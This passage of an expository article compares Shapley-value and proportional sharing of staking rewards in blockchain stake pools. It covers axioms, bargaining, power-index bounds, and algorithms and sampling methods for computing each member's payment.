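| Pool B: the 16-coin member, when an 8-coin member leaves | −1/6 | +1/10 |
| Pool C: an 8-coin member, when the 16-coin member leaves | +1/10 | +1/12 |
| Pool C: the 16-coin member, when an 8-coin member leaves | +1/10 | +1/15 |

The table shows how the condition affects bargaining. Under proportional sharing in Pool B, the 16-coin member can threaten an 8-coin member with the loss of 1/5 of the reward by leaving, but would gain if the 8-coin member left. Under the Shapley value, neither of two members can threaten the other with a larger loss than they face in return.

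Balanced contributions and full payout together determine every payment, starting from the smallest pools. In Pool A, anyone's departure leaves the others with nothing, so the three payments must be equal. In Pool B, the gap between the payments to the 16-coin member and an 8-coin member must equal what the 16-coin member gets in Pool A minus what an 8-coin member gets in a pool of three 8-coin members, which is $1/3 - 0$. If an 8-coin member gets $s$, then $(s + 1/3) + 3s = 1$, so $s = 1/6$. In Pool C, the gap is $1/2 - 1/4$, so $(s + 1/4) + 4s = 1$ and $s = 3/20$.

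Hart and Mas-Colell's *Potential, Value, and Consistency* gives an even shorter way to organise the calculation. It proves that there is exactly one way to assign every game a number, its potential, so that the drops in potential from removing each player separately add up to the game's worth. Each player's Shapley payment is the drop from removing that player. A pool below the threshold has potential 0, Pool A has 1/3, Pool B has 1/2, a pool of four 8-coin members has 1/4 and Pool C has 13/20. Removing the 16-coin member from Pool C leaves the four 8-coin members, so that member's payment is $13/20 - 1/4 = 2/5$.

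In *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025) regard balanced contributions, unlike additivity, as a fairness principle. They also extend it to games in which a group's earnings depend on how the outsiders organise themselves. The stake-pool model leaves out such effects, although on a real blockchain the reward per validator can depend on how much everyone else has staked.

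Because equal gains require a comparison between people, Myerson also allowed weights, so that one member's gain can count for more than another's. Weighting by stake gives proportional shares in a pool of 31 and 1, where the members get 31/32 and 1/32, but not in Pool B. There the 16-coin member gets 1/2 in each trio game and 2/5 in the four-person game, for a total of $3/2 - 4/5 = 7/10$, and the 8-coin members get 1/10 each. This is further from proportional than the ordinary Shapley value because the larger stake counts twice, once by making the 16-coin member essential and again as a weight.

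### Axioms that lead to proportional sharing

The case for proportional sharing starts from a different concern, that people will change the names under which they hold their resources. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Xi Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) asked what is special about Bitcoin's practice of paying miners, on average, in proportion to computing power. Two of their four conditions are that the rule must ignore names and pay out the whole reward. The third is that nobody can gain by splitting their resources between several names. The fourth is that no group can make all its members better off by merging into one name and dividing the proceeds proportionally.

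Only proportional sharing meets all four. To see why, suppose one member holds 31 coins and another holds one. If 32 people held one coin each, they would each get 1/32, because the rule ignores names. If the 31-coin member got less than 31/32, that member could register 31 names with one coin each and collect 31/32. If the member got more than 31/32, 31 people with one coin each could merge, share the larger payment equally and all be better off. The member must therefore get exactly 31/32. The proof for a pool with several large members repeats this step for each of them.

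The total number of coins stays at 32, so the argument doesn't depend on the threshold. The theorem therefore holds for any winning stake pool whose members hold whole coins, even though Chen and colleagues intended it for mining. The Shapley value ignores names and pays out the whole reward, so it must fail one of the two conditions on names. In this pool it fails the one on splitting.

Relaxing the conditions allows other rules. Paying in proportion to the squares of the stakes would give 961/962 and 1/962, which discourages splitting but rewards merging. Using square roots would give about 0.85 and 0.15, which rewards splitting. Chen and colleagues also considered rules that may hold back part of the reward. Under a somewhat stronger condition on merging, the only such rules left are proportional shares multiplied by a factor that depends on the total stake and never falls as the total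 grows. A threshold reward shared proportionally is one of these rules, with a factor of 0 below 32 coins and 1 from there on.

The result changes for Bitcoin, where the protocol pays the whole reward to one winner at random. Chen and colleagues prove that if miners dislike risk, no such rule that ever pays anything can ignore miners' names, stay within its budget and prevent both splitting and merging. Two equal miners would rather merge and share the reward than gamble separately. A stake pool that pays each member a fixed fraction avoids this problem, and proportional sharing is again the only rule that meets the conditions. As Kiayias and colleagues note, Chen and colleagues don't model how pools form, so the theorem doesn't cover someone dividing a stake between several pools.

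In *On Reward Sharing in Blockchain Mining Pools*, Can, Hougaard and Pourpouneh derive proportional sharing without any condition on names. They attach payments to "shares", the partial solutions that miners submit as evidence of work, and ask how these payments should change when one more share arrives before the pool finds a block. One fairness condition requires the payments for all earlier shares to fall by the same amount, and the other requires them to fall by the same ratio. If both hold and the payments do fall, they must have been equal before the new share arrived. The two conditions still allow a rule that pays the early shares equally and later ones nothing. In a stake pool, such a rule could pay the first 32 coins equally and pay the surplus coins nothing. Can, Hougaard and Pourpouneh exclude it by requiring a positive payment for every share, partly because every share took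 work.

They note that their equal-amount condition resembles Myerson's idea of fairness. If the players are coins instead of people, all the coins in a pool are interchangeable, so the Shapley value pays them equally. Adding up the payments to each owner's coins then gives proportional sharing. Both rules therefore satisfy the Shapley axioms, one with people as the players and the other with coins.

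In a claims problem, an estate is too small to pay everyone who has a claim on it. For a pool, the reward is the estate and the stakes are the claims. O'Neill proved in 1982 that, given some standard conditions such as equal treatment of equal claims, the proportional rule is the only one under which merging or splitting claims never changes the total that the claimants involved receive. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) reviews this result and its successors, and studies people who exaggerate their claims. Pool members would find it hard to exaggerate their stakes, because anyone can count the coins on a blockchain, but they can easily hold coins under extra names, so O'Neill's condition addresses the likelier kind of manipulation.

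Other rules for claims problems give the same split as the Shapley value here. Suppose the reward is one coin and the claims are 31 and 1. The constrained equal awards rule pays everyone the same amount up to their claim, so each person gets half. Under the random arrival rule, claimants arrive in a random order and take what they are owed until the money runs out. Whoever comes first takes the whole coin here, so each person again gets half on average. O'Neill also introduced this rule, and *On proportionality in multi-issue problems with crossed claims* (2022) links it to the Shapley value.

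One argument for proportional sharing in mining pools does not apply to a stake pool. *Anonymized risk sharing* (2022) derives the proportional split from four axioms about sharing risk. Under the resulting rule, each miner gets the reward times the probability that they found the block, given that someone in the pool did. Miners have such a probability because they would have found some blocks alone. A person with 16 coins is below the threshold and would have earned nothing alone, so the rule has no corresponding probability to use.

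### Indispensable people or equally exposed coins

In the pool of 31 and 1, the argument for paying each person half is that neither can earn anything without the other. The owner of the single coin could reasonably say that 1/32 is a poor return for making the whole reward possible. But the pool needs each of the other 31 coins just as much, so half each follows only if the rule counts owners instead of coins. On a blockchain, the members of a pool appear as addresses, and their owners are often unknown.

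Cost and risk support proportional sharing. Every coin in the pool gives up the same alternative uses, and if the protocol destroys part of a badly run validator's stake, every coin is exposed to the same loss. Suppose the validator earns one coin a year. Under the Shapley value, the one-coin member makes 50% on their stake and the 31-coin member makes 1.6%. Under proportional sharing, both make about 3.1%.

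The Shapley value can take such costs into account if the game includes them. Suppose each coin could earn $r$ somewhere else in the time it takes the pool to earn its reward of 1. The two members then have something to fall back on, and only the excess $1 - 32r$ depends on their cooperation. The Shapley value gives each member what their own coins could have earned elsewhere and splits the excess equally:

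$$31r + \frac{1-32r}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad r + \frac{1-32r}{2}.$$

If the coins have no other use, $r$ is 0 and each member gets half. If they could earn half the pool's rate elsewhere, $r$ is 1/64 and the payments are 47/64 and 17/64. If they could earn the full rate, $r$ is 1/32 and the payments are exactly proportional. So the disagreement is partly factual, about how much the coins could earn outside the pool. Large pools that accept deposits of any size and pay every coin the same rate bring $r$ close to 1/32, less their fee.

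The half share also depends on who else is in the pool. If a second person with one coin joins, the pool needs only one of the two small members, and the payments become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The first one-coin member loses two thirds of their income because of a newcomer whose coin adds nothing to the reward. People with a spare coin were available all along, but they don't affect the Shapley value until they join. In a network with many small stakers, the Shapley value can therefore pay a lone small partner far more than they could get by bargaining. If the partner were the only person with a spare coin, 1/32 would look too low, and they would have good reason to hold out for more.

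## How far can a member's payment depart from the member's stake?

The Shapley value can pay a member who contributes one coin many times the proportional share when the pool needs that coin to reach the threshold. It can also pay nothing to a member who contributes more than one coin. Suppose three members contribute 20, 20 and 5 coins, and the threshold is 32. The two 20-coin members have 40 coins together, which is enough to earn the reward, but either of them with only the 5-coin member has 25, which is not. Since the 5-coin member never changes whether a group reaches the threshold, the 20-coin members get half the reward each and the 5-coin member gets nothing, despite contributing a ninth of the coins.

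### Payments that jump

If the third member adds coins, their payment stays at zero until their stake reaches 12. Then any two of the three can earn the reward, so each gets 1/3. The twelfth coin therefore moves 1/3 of the reward from the other two members to the third. Extra coins after that add nothing.

| Third member's stake | Shapley payment | Proportional payment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 11% |
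| 11 | 0 | 22% |
| 12 | 33% | 23% |
| 20 | 33% | 33% |
| 31 | 33% | 44% |

The Shapley payments depend only on which groups can reach the threshold. With three members, none of whom can reach it alone, the only possible splits are 1/3 each, 1/2 to two members and nothing to the other, or 2/3 to one member and 1/6 to each of the others. The payments therefore jump from one split to another as stakes change, while proportional shares can take any value in between.

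Any other rule that depends only on which groups can reach the threshold has the same difficulty. *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index* (Kurz, 2018) cites a proof that, for any such rule and any threshold set as a fraction of the total stake, there are stakes for which some member's payment differs from the proportional share by at least a sixth of the reward.

Many small members together can also be powerless. Kurz (2018), in *Approximating power by weights*, describes a company whose three main shareholders own 35%, 34% and 17%. Any two of them form a majority, but none of them can form one with only the small shareholders, who own the other 14% and so have no power. The same happens in a pool with a threshold of 32 coins, three large members with stakes of 17, 16 and 16, and fourteen members with one coin each. Any two of the large members reach the threshold, but the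 17-coin member and all the small ones together have only 31 coins. The small members therefore earn nothing, although they hold 2/9 of the coins.

These departures do not favour large or small members in general. If the members' coins are laid end to end in order of arrival, the pivotal member is the one whose coins cover the 32nd place. With stakes of 20, 20 and 12, the 12-coin member's coins cover 12 of the 52 places in every order, so that member is pivotal for 12 of the 52 possible whole-number thresholds. Their average payment over all 52 thresholds is therefore 12/52, which is exactly the proportional share. *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* (2025) uses a more general form of this result to compute how the Shapley value divides an estate among claimants.

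A member's payment can vary widely around its average across thresholds. The 12-coin member gets 1/3 of the reward at thresholds of 1 to 12, 21 to 32 and 41 to 52, and nothing at the others, so raising the threshold from 32 to 33 would leave them with nothing. *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (2016) notes that minute changes in the threshold can cause such "acute fluctuations". Since a protocol fixes a single threshold, a member who does badly at 32 never receives the higher payments they would have earned at other thresholds.

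### More coins never earn less than fewer coins

Within one pool, a member never earns less than someone with a smaller stake. If the two members trade places in any order where the smaller one is pivotal, the larger one becomes pivotal. The coins already in the pool when the larger member arrives are the same as before the trade, or fewer if the larger member had originally arrived earlier. They still fall short of the threshold, and the larger member's coins are enough to reach it. Different orders remain different after the trade, so the larger member is pivotal in at least as many orders as the smaller one.

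Adding coins also never reduces a member's payment if the other stakes stay the same, because a member who is pivotal in an order with 10 coins is still pivotal in that order with 11.

Neither guarantee limits how uneven the payments can be. In a pool with stakes of 26, 25, 6 and 6 and a threshold of 32, the 26-coin member can reach the threshold with any one partner, while the 25-coin member and a 6-coin member together have only 31. The payments are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 of the reward, so the 26-coin member earns three times as much as the 25-coin member, who earns the same as a member with 6 coins.

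### The paradox of new members

The guarantees also don't cover changes in membership. The 16-coin member's share rises from 1/3 in Pool A to 1/2 in Pool B, then falls to 2/5 in Pool C. The rise is an example of the paradox of new members, in which a member's power increases when others join. Brams and Affuso (1976) identified the paradox in voting bodies in *Power and size*, and found real cases in the United States Electoral College and the European Community's Council of Ministers.

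Luxembourg is the clearest European case of a member with votes but no power. Before 1973 it had one of the Council's 17 votes, and a decision needed 12. The other five countries had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes. Because these numbers are all even, they could never add up to 11, so Luxembourg's vote could never complete a majority. When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined, Luxembourg's share fell to 2 votes out of 58, but it was no longer powerless.

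Small stakers can also gain from a newcomer. In a pool with stakes of 20, 12 and 12, the 20-coin member is essential and the payments are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If someone with 8 coins joins, the newcomer and the two 12-coin members can reach 32 together, so the 20-coin member is no longer essential. The payments become 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12, so each 12-coin member's payment rises by half. Under proportional sharing, a newcomer always reduces everyone else's share.

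*The Paradox of New Members* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2007) tested whether the paradox also occurs when people bargain, and not only when payments are averaged over imaginary orders of arrival. In the experiment, 160 students bargained over 120 points. In some groups, three players had 3, 2 and 2 votes and needed 5 to pass a proposal, which is the same game as the pool of 20, 12 and 12. Other groups had a fourth player with one vote, who corresponds to the 8-coin newcomer. In each round every player proposed a division, the computer picked one at random, and the group voted on it.

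The Shapley value would give the two-vote players 20 points each without the fourth player and 30 each with the fourth player. Drouvelis and colleagues predicted a much larger change for selfish players in this particular bargaining game, from 1 point to about 30. The two-vote players earned more on average when the fourth player was present. This supports the direction of the change the Shapley value gives, although the size of the change depends on how people bargain.

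### How far the payments can go

*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) measures stakes in whole units and calls a member large if they hold more than one unit. It proves that in every pool, the large members together get at most twice their proportional share. There is no matching lower limit, and the upper limit does not apply to a large member taken alone.

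The pools below have a threshold of 32 and a unit of one coin. Some come close to the limits, and others show cases where there is no limit.

| Stakes | Who | Share of the stake | Shapley payment | Payment ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31, and thirty-one members with 1 | the 31-coin member | 1/2 | 31/32 | 1.94 |
| 16, and sixteen members with 1 | the 16-coin member | 1/2 | 1/17 | 0.12 |
| 29, 2, 1 | the 2-coin member | 1/16 | 1/3 | 5.33 |
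| 29, 2, 1 | the 29-coin and 2-coin members together | 31/32 | 2/3 | 0.69 |

The 31-coin member receives so much because it needs only one of the thirty-one small members to reach the threshold, while all of them together are one coin short. In Gafni and colleagues' example, a large member's stake equals the threshold, and that member takes the whole reward while holding barely more than half of the stake. The stake-pool model excludes such a member, but the 31-coin member is only one coin short of the threshold. With smaller units, the ratio can get arbitrarily close to 2.

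The 16-coin member's pool is exactly full, so every member is essential and all are paid equally. Dividing the other 16 coins among more members therefore pushes the 16-coin member's payment towards zero. In the pool of 29, 2 and 1 coins, every member is also essential and gets 1/3 of the reward, which is more than five times the 2-coin member's proportional share. The cap still holds for the 29-coin and 2-coin members together, because the 29-coin member gets much less than its proportional share.

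To prove the cap, Gafni and colleagues first find the least that the small members can get. Suppose there are $m$ small members and the large members hold $B$ units in total. If the small members together always get at least

$$\frac{m-B}{m+B},$$

then the large members get at most $2B/(m+B)$, which is twice their proportional share. When $B$ is at least as large as $m$, the large members already hold half the stake or more, so twice their share is the whole reward and there is nothing to prove.

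For the remaining pools, the proof is by induction on the threshold. At a threshold of one unit, the first member to arrive is pivotal, and the small members easily get the required amount. At a higher threshold, the cases depend on who arrives first. After a small member arrives, the others face a threshold one unit lower with one fewer small member. After a large member with $a$ units arrives, the others face a threshold $a$ units lower without that member. The bound is already proved for these lower thresholds, and averaging over the possible first arrivals proves it for the current one.

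The proof also shows that the cap guarantees small stakers part of the reward only if together they hold more than half of the stake. The thirty-one small members in the table hold exactly half and together receive 1/32 of the reward.

A different kind of limit does apply to a single large member. Gafni and colleagues proved that nobody's share of the reward exceeds their number of units divided by the number of people in the pool. If we fix the order in which everyone else arrives and insert the member at each possible position, the total already in the pool is a different whole number of units each time, and a member with $a$ units is pivotal for at most $a$ of those totals. In Pool B, with a unit of 8 coins, the limit for the 16-coin member is 2/4, which is what that member gets. The limit is useful in a pool of many similar members, but weak if a few people hold tiny amounts, because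 the unit can't be larger than the smallest stake and a large member then has many units.

Real small stakers also hold different amounts. Gafni and colleagues used a computer to check pools where small stakes can vary by up to nearly a factor of two. Small stakers held fewer than 25 units in total in every pool they tried, and the large members still got less than 1.9 times their share.

They also conjectured, more generally, that if the large members divide their stakes among several names in the same pool, their combined payment never falls below half of what it was. The proven cap is the special case in which the large members divide everything into single units, because payments are then proportional to stake. A search through 5.8 million small pools and 1.2 billion ways of dividing the stakes found no counterexample, and the worst case cut the payment by a factor of 1.96. No proof or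 counterexample seems to have appeared since 2021, so the question is probably still open.

### When payments approach stakes

Extreme cases matter less if ordinary pools pay roughly in proportion to stake. Several theorems describe when they do, and the picture of coins laid end to end in a line helps explain them. Far from both ends of the line, a member with twice as many coins is about twice as likely to cover a given place, so payments are roughly proportional to stake. At the very end, stake has no effect because every member is equally likely to be last.

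Neyman's theorem, which requires the threshold and the surplus to be many times the largest stake, makes this precise. It doesn't specify how many times. Kurz has conjectured an explicit limit. In a stake pool, it would mean that the differences between the Shapley and proportional payments, added up over all members, come to at most

$$5 \times \frac{\text{largest stake}}{\text{the smaller of the threshold and the surplus}}.$$

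Kurz checked this for all weighted voting games with up to nine players. If it is true in general, the differences would add up to at most 1/2 in a pool that has a surplus of 10 and whose members hold at most one coin each. At most a quarter of the reward would then go to different people than under proportional sharing.

Neyman's theorem concerns the total difference, so a particular tiny member could still get twice their share or nothing. Lindner and Machover used the theorem in 2004 to prove that, as a pool grows by adding members of a few fixed sizes, the ratio between any two members' payments approaches the ratio between their stakes. This holds if each size keeps a substantial part of the total stake and the threshold stays the same fraction of that total.

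Large stakers need separate treatment, because their stakes don't become negligible as the pool gains members. Shapiro and Shapley (1978) held the large voters' weights fixed and let all the others shrink. *Ready for the design of voting rules?* (2014) reports that they found a formula for the limit of each large voter's power. That limit is generally not proportional to the voter's weight. In the 40-coin pool with one 16-coin member and an ocean, the large member's limit is 1/3, although it holds 2/5 of the stake.

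These theorems set no limit for a pool that is just full, because its surplus is zero and even Kurz's limit becomes infinite. If all the members are small, however, one spare coin brings payments much closer to stakes. In the full pool with 16 one-coin members and 32 half-coin members, the one-coin members hold half the coins but get a third of the reward. If two more half-coin members join, the one-coin members get 47.3% of the reward and hold 48.5% of the coins.

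For a 16-coin member, by contrast, Neyman's theorem would apply only if the surplus were many times 16, and the pool would then have enough coins for several validators. Pools have little reason to build up such a surplus, so they will tend to stay close to full, where the Shapley value and proportional sharing can differ most.

Researchers who design voting systems can also choose the threshold. Gafni and colleagues summarise several studies which found that, when weights are drawn at random, a threshold of about half the total weight makes power nearly proportional to weight with high probability. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) cites a related finding that a small player's Shapley–Shubik power stays close to its weight for a wide range of thresholds from one half upwards.

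Stakers can't choose the threshold, but they can change the total stake. To make 32 coins half of the total, they would have to collect 64, which is enough for two validators. Even then, a member's payment can still be far from the member's stake, because these results are about typical weights. In the pool with one 31-coin member and thirty-one small ones, the threshold is 52% of the total, and the large member gets nearly everything.

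### The Banzhaf index departs further

Other measures of power can differ more from stakes than the Shapley value does. The Banzhaf index counts every group equally, which is equivalent to each member tossing a coin to decide whether to take part. Gafni and colleagues give an example with one member who holds 3,200 units, 64,000 members with one unit each, and a threshold of 33,600. Coin tosses would bring in about 32,000 of the small members, give or take a few hundred. The large member is pivotal whenever between 30,400 and 33,599 of them take part, which is practically always. The large member's scaled Banzhaf index is therefore almost 1, although they hold 1/21, or 4.8%, of the stake. By the formula for one large staker, their Shapley payment is 3,200/64,001, or 5.0%, of the reward.

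In larger examples of this kind, the ratio of the Banzhaf index to the stake grows without limit. Kurz shows that no version of Neyman's theorem can hold for the Banzhaf index. For example, if equal numbers of members hold one and two units, the index does not approach the stakes as the pool grows unless the threshold is half of the total. A pool with fewer than 64 coins always has a threshold above half of the total.

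Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) note in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* that a member's Banzhaf index can also fall when they take over someone else's coins. Suppose the threshold is 11 and the members' stakes are 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If the 6-coin member buys out a one-coin member, the buyer's scaled Banzhaf index drops from 0.478 to 0.472. The buyer's Shapley payment rises from 0.524 to 0.533, and a takeover of this kind never reduces it.

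For dividing money, these are good reasons to prefer the Shapley value. Researchers still use the Banzhaf index to study influence over decisions, including on blockchains. In *Swimming with Whales*, Zhang, Schneider and colleagues (2026) applied it to Project Catalyst, where holders of Cardano's coin, ADA, vote in proportion to their stake on which projects to fund. In the funding round they studied, 61,092 addresses registered and about 7,050 voted. The median registered stake was 3,604 ADA, the mean was 78,628, and the largest was 182 million, a little under 4% of all registered stake.

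Zhang and colleagues first proved that no voting rule of this kind can make Banzhaf power proportional to stake in every case. The index is a count of groups divided by the number of possible groups, so it can't take arbitrarily small positive values. If one person's stake grows large enough, the others' relative stakes fall below the smallest positive index, so they must have either too much power or none. The 20, 20 and 5 pool has the same problem under the Shapley value.

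Zhang and colleagues then simulated groups of 30 to 80 voters, with stakes drawn from a distribution fitted to the Catalyst data. The ratio of power to stake varied most between voters when the threshold was close to zero or to the whole stake, and least when it was about half. It also varied more with Catalyst's unequal stakes than with more even ones. A Catalyst project needed support from only about 7% of the stake to win funding, so they conclude that the low threshold makes the imbalance worse. Their own project got 92% of its votes from a single large holder.

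The simulated groups are much smaller than the real electorate, in which another project won funding with over 500 million votes and without the largest holder's support. The simulations are therefore better evidence about how the threshold affects power than about how much power Catalyst's largest holders have. Reversing the order of arrival turns a threshold near zero into one equally near the total, so both give members the same power. In proportion to total stake, a threshold of 32 in a pool with 34.4 coins is as close to the total as Catalyst's threshold is to zero.

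## How can a pool compute and pay these amounts?

The formulas for one large staker work only when the other members all have equal stakes or negligible ones. A pool with twenty different stakes needs a general method that avoids checking every order in which the members could join, since that would take 77 years at a billion orders a second.

Counting groups takes much less computation than counting arrival orders, because a member's payment depends on who arrived earlier but not on their sequence. In a pool of twenty, the other nineteen members can form 524,288 groups, which a laptop can check quickly. But the number doubles with each new member and reaches about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> in a pool of a hundred.

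Deng and Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that computing the Shapley payments in a weighted voting game is #P-hard ("sharp-P hard"). #P is the class of problems that count solutions, where any proposed solution is easy to check. Here a solution is a group that a given member would bring to the threshold. Checking a group takes a few additions, but the number of groups can be very large. "Hard" means that a fast way to compute the payments for every pool would also give a fast way to solve every problem in #P, and nobody has found one.

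*Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* (Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui, 2021) lists two easier problems that are also hard. Deciding whether a member's payment is above zero is NP-complete, and no fast method can estimate every payment to within a constant factor unless P = NP. To find out whether a 5-coin member is paid anything, for example, you have to check whether some group of the other members holds at least 27 coins but fewer than 32.

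These results concern the worst cases, in which the stakes are numbers with many digits. If every stake is a whole number of coins, a group below the threshold can have only 32 totals, from 0 to 31. Many groups then share the same total, so a pool can count them together.

### Counting groups by size and stake

Let $c(t,w)$ be the number of groups that have $t$ members and hold $w$ coins in total. The count starts with one group, the empty one, and the members enter the table one at a time. When a member with stake $a$ enters, every existing group produces a second group that includes the new member:

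$$c_{\text{new}}(t,w) = c_{\text{old}}(t,w) + c_{\text{old}}(t-1,\,w-a).$$

Groups that reach the threshold can be dropped, because nobody who joins them later is pivotal.

In Pool B, [32; 16, 8, 8, 8], the 16-coin member enters first and gives one single with 16 coins. The first 8-coin member adds a single with 8 coins and a pair with 24. After the other two have entered, the table is complete:

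| Members in the group | 0 coins | 8 coins | 16 coins | 24 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To find member $i$'s payment, the pool needs the same table for everyone except $i$. It can get this by running the step backwards, starting with the smallest groups:

$$c_i(t,w) = c(t,w) - c_i(t-1,\,w-a_i).$$

Member $i$ is pivotal for the groups in this new table whose totals lie between $h-a_i$ and $h-1$. Each group of size $t$ has weight $t!\,(n-t-1)!/n!$, as in the general formula.

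For an 8-coin member, the relevant totals run from 24 to 31. The full table has three pairs and one trio with 24 coins. The trio and one of the pairs include this member, so two pairs remain and the payment is 2 × 2/24 = 1/6. For the 16-coin member, the relevant totals run from 16 to 31. Three pairs and one trio in this range exclude this member, so the payment is 3 × 2/24 + 6/24 = 1/2.

### A faster algorithm

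The table has about $n$ rows and $h$ columns, and the pool must go through it once for each of the $n$ members, so the work grows like $n^2h$. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) reports that this was the best known running time for computing every member's payment, and gives an algorithm that reduces it to about $nh\log h$.

They treat the table as a polynomial. In the product

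$$(1+yx^{a_1})(1+yx^{a_2})\cdots(1+yx^{a_n}),$$

the coefficient of $y^t x^w$ is exactly $c(t,w)$, since choosing a term from each bracket amounts to choosing who is in the group. Multiplying the brackets one by one is the slow method. Kakimura and Terai take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum of short series, and then convert the sum back with the fast Fourier transform, a standard tool for multiplying long polynomials. (A formal power series is a polynomial that may have infinitely many terms. The algorithm keeps only the terms below the threshold.)

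When the calculation removes a member, running totals along each row reduce the sum over that member's range to a single subtraction. The backward step moves through the row in jumps of $a_i$, so it takes few steps for a member with a large stake. Members with equal stakes get equal payments, so the pool needs only one calculation for each different stake.

For a pool of 1,000 members with stakes measured in thousandths of a coin, the threshold is 32,000 units, so $n^2h$ is 32 billion and $nh\log_2 h$ is about 480 million. The ratio of about 67 is only a rough guide, because the formulas leave out constant factors and treat every addition as one step, although the counts in such a pool can have about 300 digits. Kakimura and Terai note that a pool can avoid such long numbers by repeating the calculation with remainders after division by different primes and then combining the results. This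 takes up to $n$ repetitions.

### Stakes in very small units

The running time depends on the number of units in the threshold, so the choice of unit matters. One ether is 10<sup>18</sup> wei, so the table would need 3.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> columns if stakes were in wei. Even with stakes in billionths of an ether, a single row with eight bytes per entry would take up 256 gigabytes.

A small pool can avoid the table by using Klinz and Woeginger's method, which Kakimura and Terai also describe. The method takes about $n^2 2^{n/2}$ steps whatever the unit. For 40 members this is under two billion steps, which is manageable, but for 100 it is far too many.

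Rounding the stakes to a coarser unit makes the table smaller but can change who is pivotal. Suppose three members hold 20, 20 and 11.6 coins. The third member gets nothing, because their stake plus either of the others is only 31.6 coins, which is below the threshold of 32. Rounding their stake to 12 coins raises their share to 1/3. If the stakes are 20, 11.6 and 0.4, they add up to exactly 32 and each member should get 1/3, but rounding gives 20, 12 and 0, and the third member gets nothing.

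Finer rounding makes such cases rarer but does not rule them out. The pool would be safer if it accepted deposits only in, say, tenths of a coin and paid out earnings instead of adding them to the stakes. The threshold is then 320 units, and the calculation is exact.

### Sampling random orders

A pool can also estimate the payments. It draws a random order of the members, adds up their coins until the total reaches 32, records which member was pivotal, and repeats. A member's estimated share is the fraction of these orders in which that member was pivotal. Each order needs at most one addition per member, and the unit in which the coins are counted hardly affects the amount of computation.

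Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of random draws strays from its true value, gives the number of orders required. For one member's estimate to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true share with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$M \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

orders. An error of 0.01 and a confidence of 95% require about 18,400, however many members the pool has. For 100 members that is at most 1.8 million additions. An error of 0.001 requires a hundred times as many orders.

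An error of 0.01 would be serious for a member whose share is 0.03, but the bound covers the worst case. With 18,400 orders, the estimate for that member would be within about 0.0025 of the true share 95% of the time. The guarantee also applies to only one member at a time. To cover all 100 members at once, the simple method needs about 41,500 orders.

Ushioda and colleagues' method covers every member with about 19,100 drawn orders, whatever the pool's size. It uses the swap that shows why a larger stake never earns less, in which a pivotal member trades places with the next larger one. These swaps link the orders into chains, and each chain contains, for some number $L$, one order for each of the $L$ largest members in which that member is pivotal. For each drawn order, the method finds its chain and credits $1/L$ to each of those $L$ members.

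In Pool B, 16 of the 24 orders fall into chains of four, and in the other eight the 16-coin member is alone. That member's expected credit is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2, and an 8-coin member's is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. The estimates also preserve the members' ranking, so sampling noise can't make the pool pay a smaller member more than a larger one, or pay different amounts to members whose true shares are equal.

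### Paying by lottery

Instead of calculating the shares, a pool could draw one random order of its members for each reward and pay the whole reward to the pivotal member. Each member's expected payment would equal their Shapley value, and the method needs no table and works with stakes in any unit.

The drawback is the variance. In Pool B, an 8-coin member would get 1/6 of a reward on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. In a daily draw, a member with a share of 1/100 would expect 3.65 wins a year, with a standard deviation of about two, and would have a 2.5% chance of winning nothing all year. Bitcoin miners formed pools to avoid such irregular income.

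The pool can reduce the variance and keep the average correct. It draws an order as before and stops when the threshold is reached, but then splits the reward equally among the essential members, those without whom the group that has arrived would fall below the threshold. Aziz, Guo and Sun (2025), in *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games*, include an equal-sharing rule of this kind among the rules whose average over all orders is the Shapley value. The average stays the same because, given the group that has arrived, each essential member was equally likely to have arrived last. In Pool B, the first three arrivals usually hold exactly 32 coins and get 1/3 each. If the 16-coin member comes last, the group has 40 coins, and that member gets the whole reward because no one else is essential. An 8-coin member now gets 1/3 half the time and nothing otherwise, which cuts the standard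 deviation from 0.37 to 0.17.

Any lottery also needs a random draw that nobody can predict or influence and every member can check. If an 8-coin member in Pool B could discard one losing draw and try again, their chance of winning would rise from 1/6 to 11/36. Ethereum publishes shared random numbers, but a validator can affect them slightly by skipping its block when it is its turn to contribute.

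Sampling also needs random numbers, but a cheater gains much less by manipulating them. With 18,400 sampled orders, someone who tried a thousand random seeds and kept the best would raise a share of 1/2 by only about 0.012.

### Paying members as they arrive

In all these methods the order of arrival is imaginary. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, asks what would happen if it were real and each person received what they added on entering. In Lim's model, a randomly chosen person from those still outside can enter at once or let someone else go first, but everyone has to enter eventually. The payments are "fully voluntary" if entering at once is always the best choice when everyone else does the same.

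Whether payments on entry are voluntary depends on how each person's contribution changes as the group grows. If contributions never rise, nobody gains by waiting to join. If they never fall, the Shapley division is stable, meaning that no group could earn more by leaving together. But Lim proves that payments on entry are then not voluntary, unless the order of arrival has no effect on anyone's contribution.

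An exactly full pool such as Pool A shows the conflict. The last of its three members to enter would take the whole reward, so all three want to wait. Yet the final division of 1/3 each is stable, because no smaller group can earn anything.

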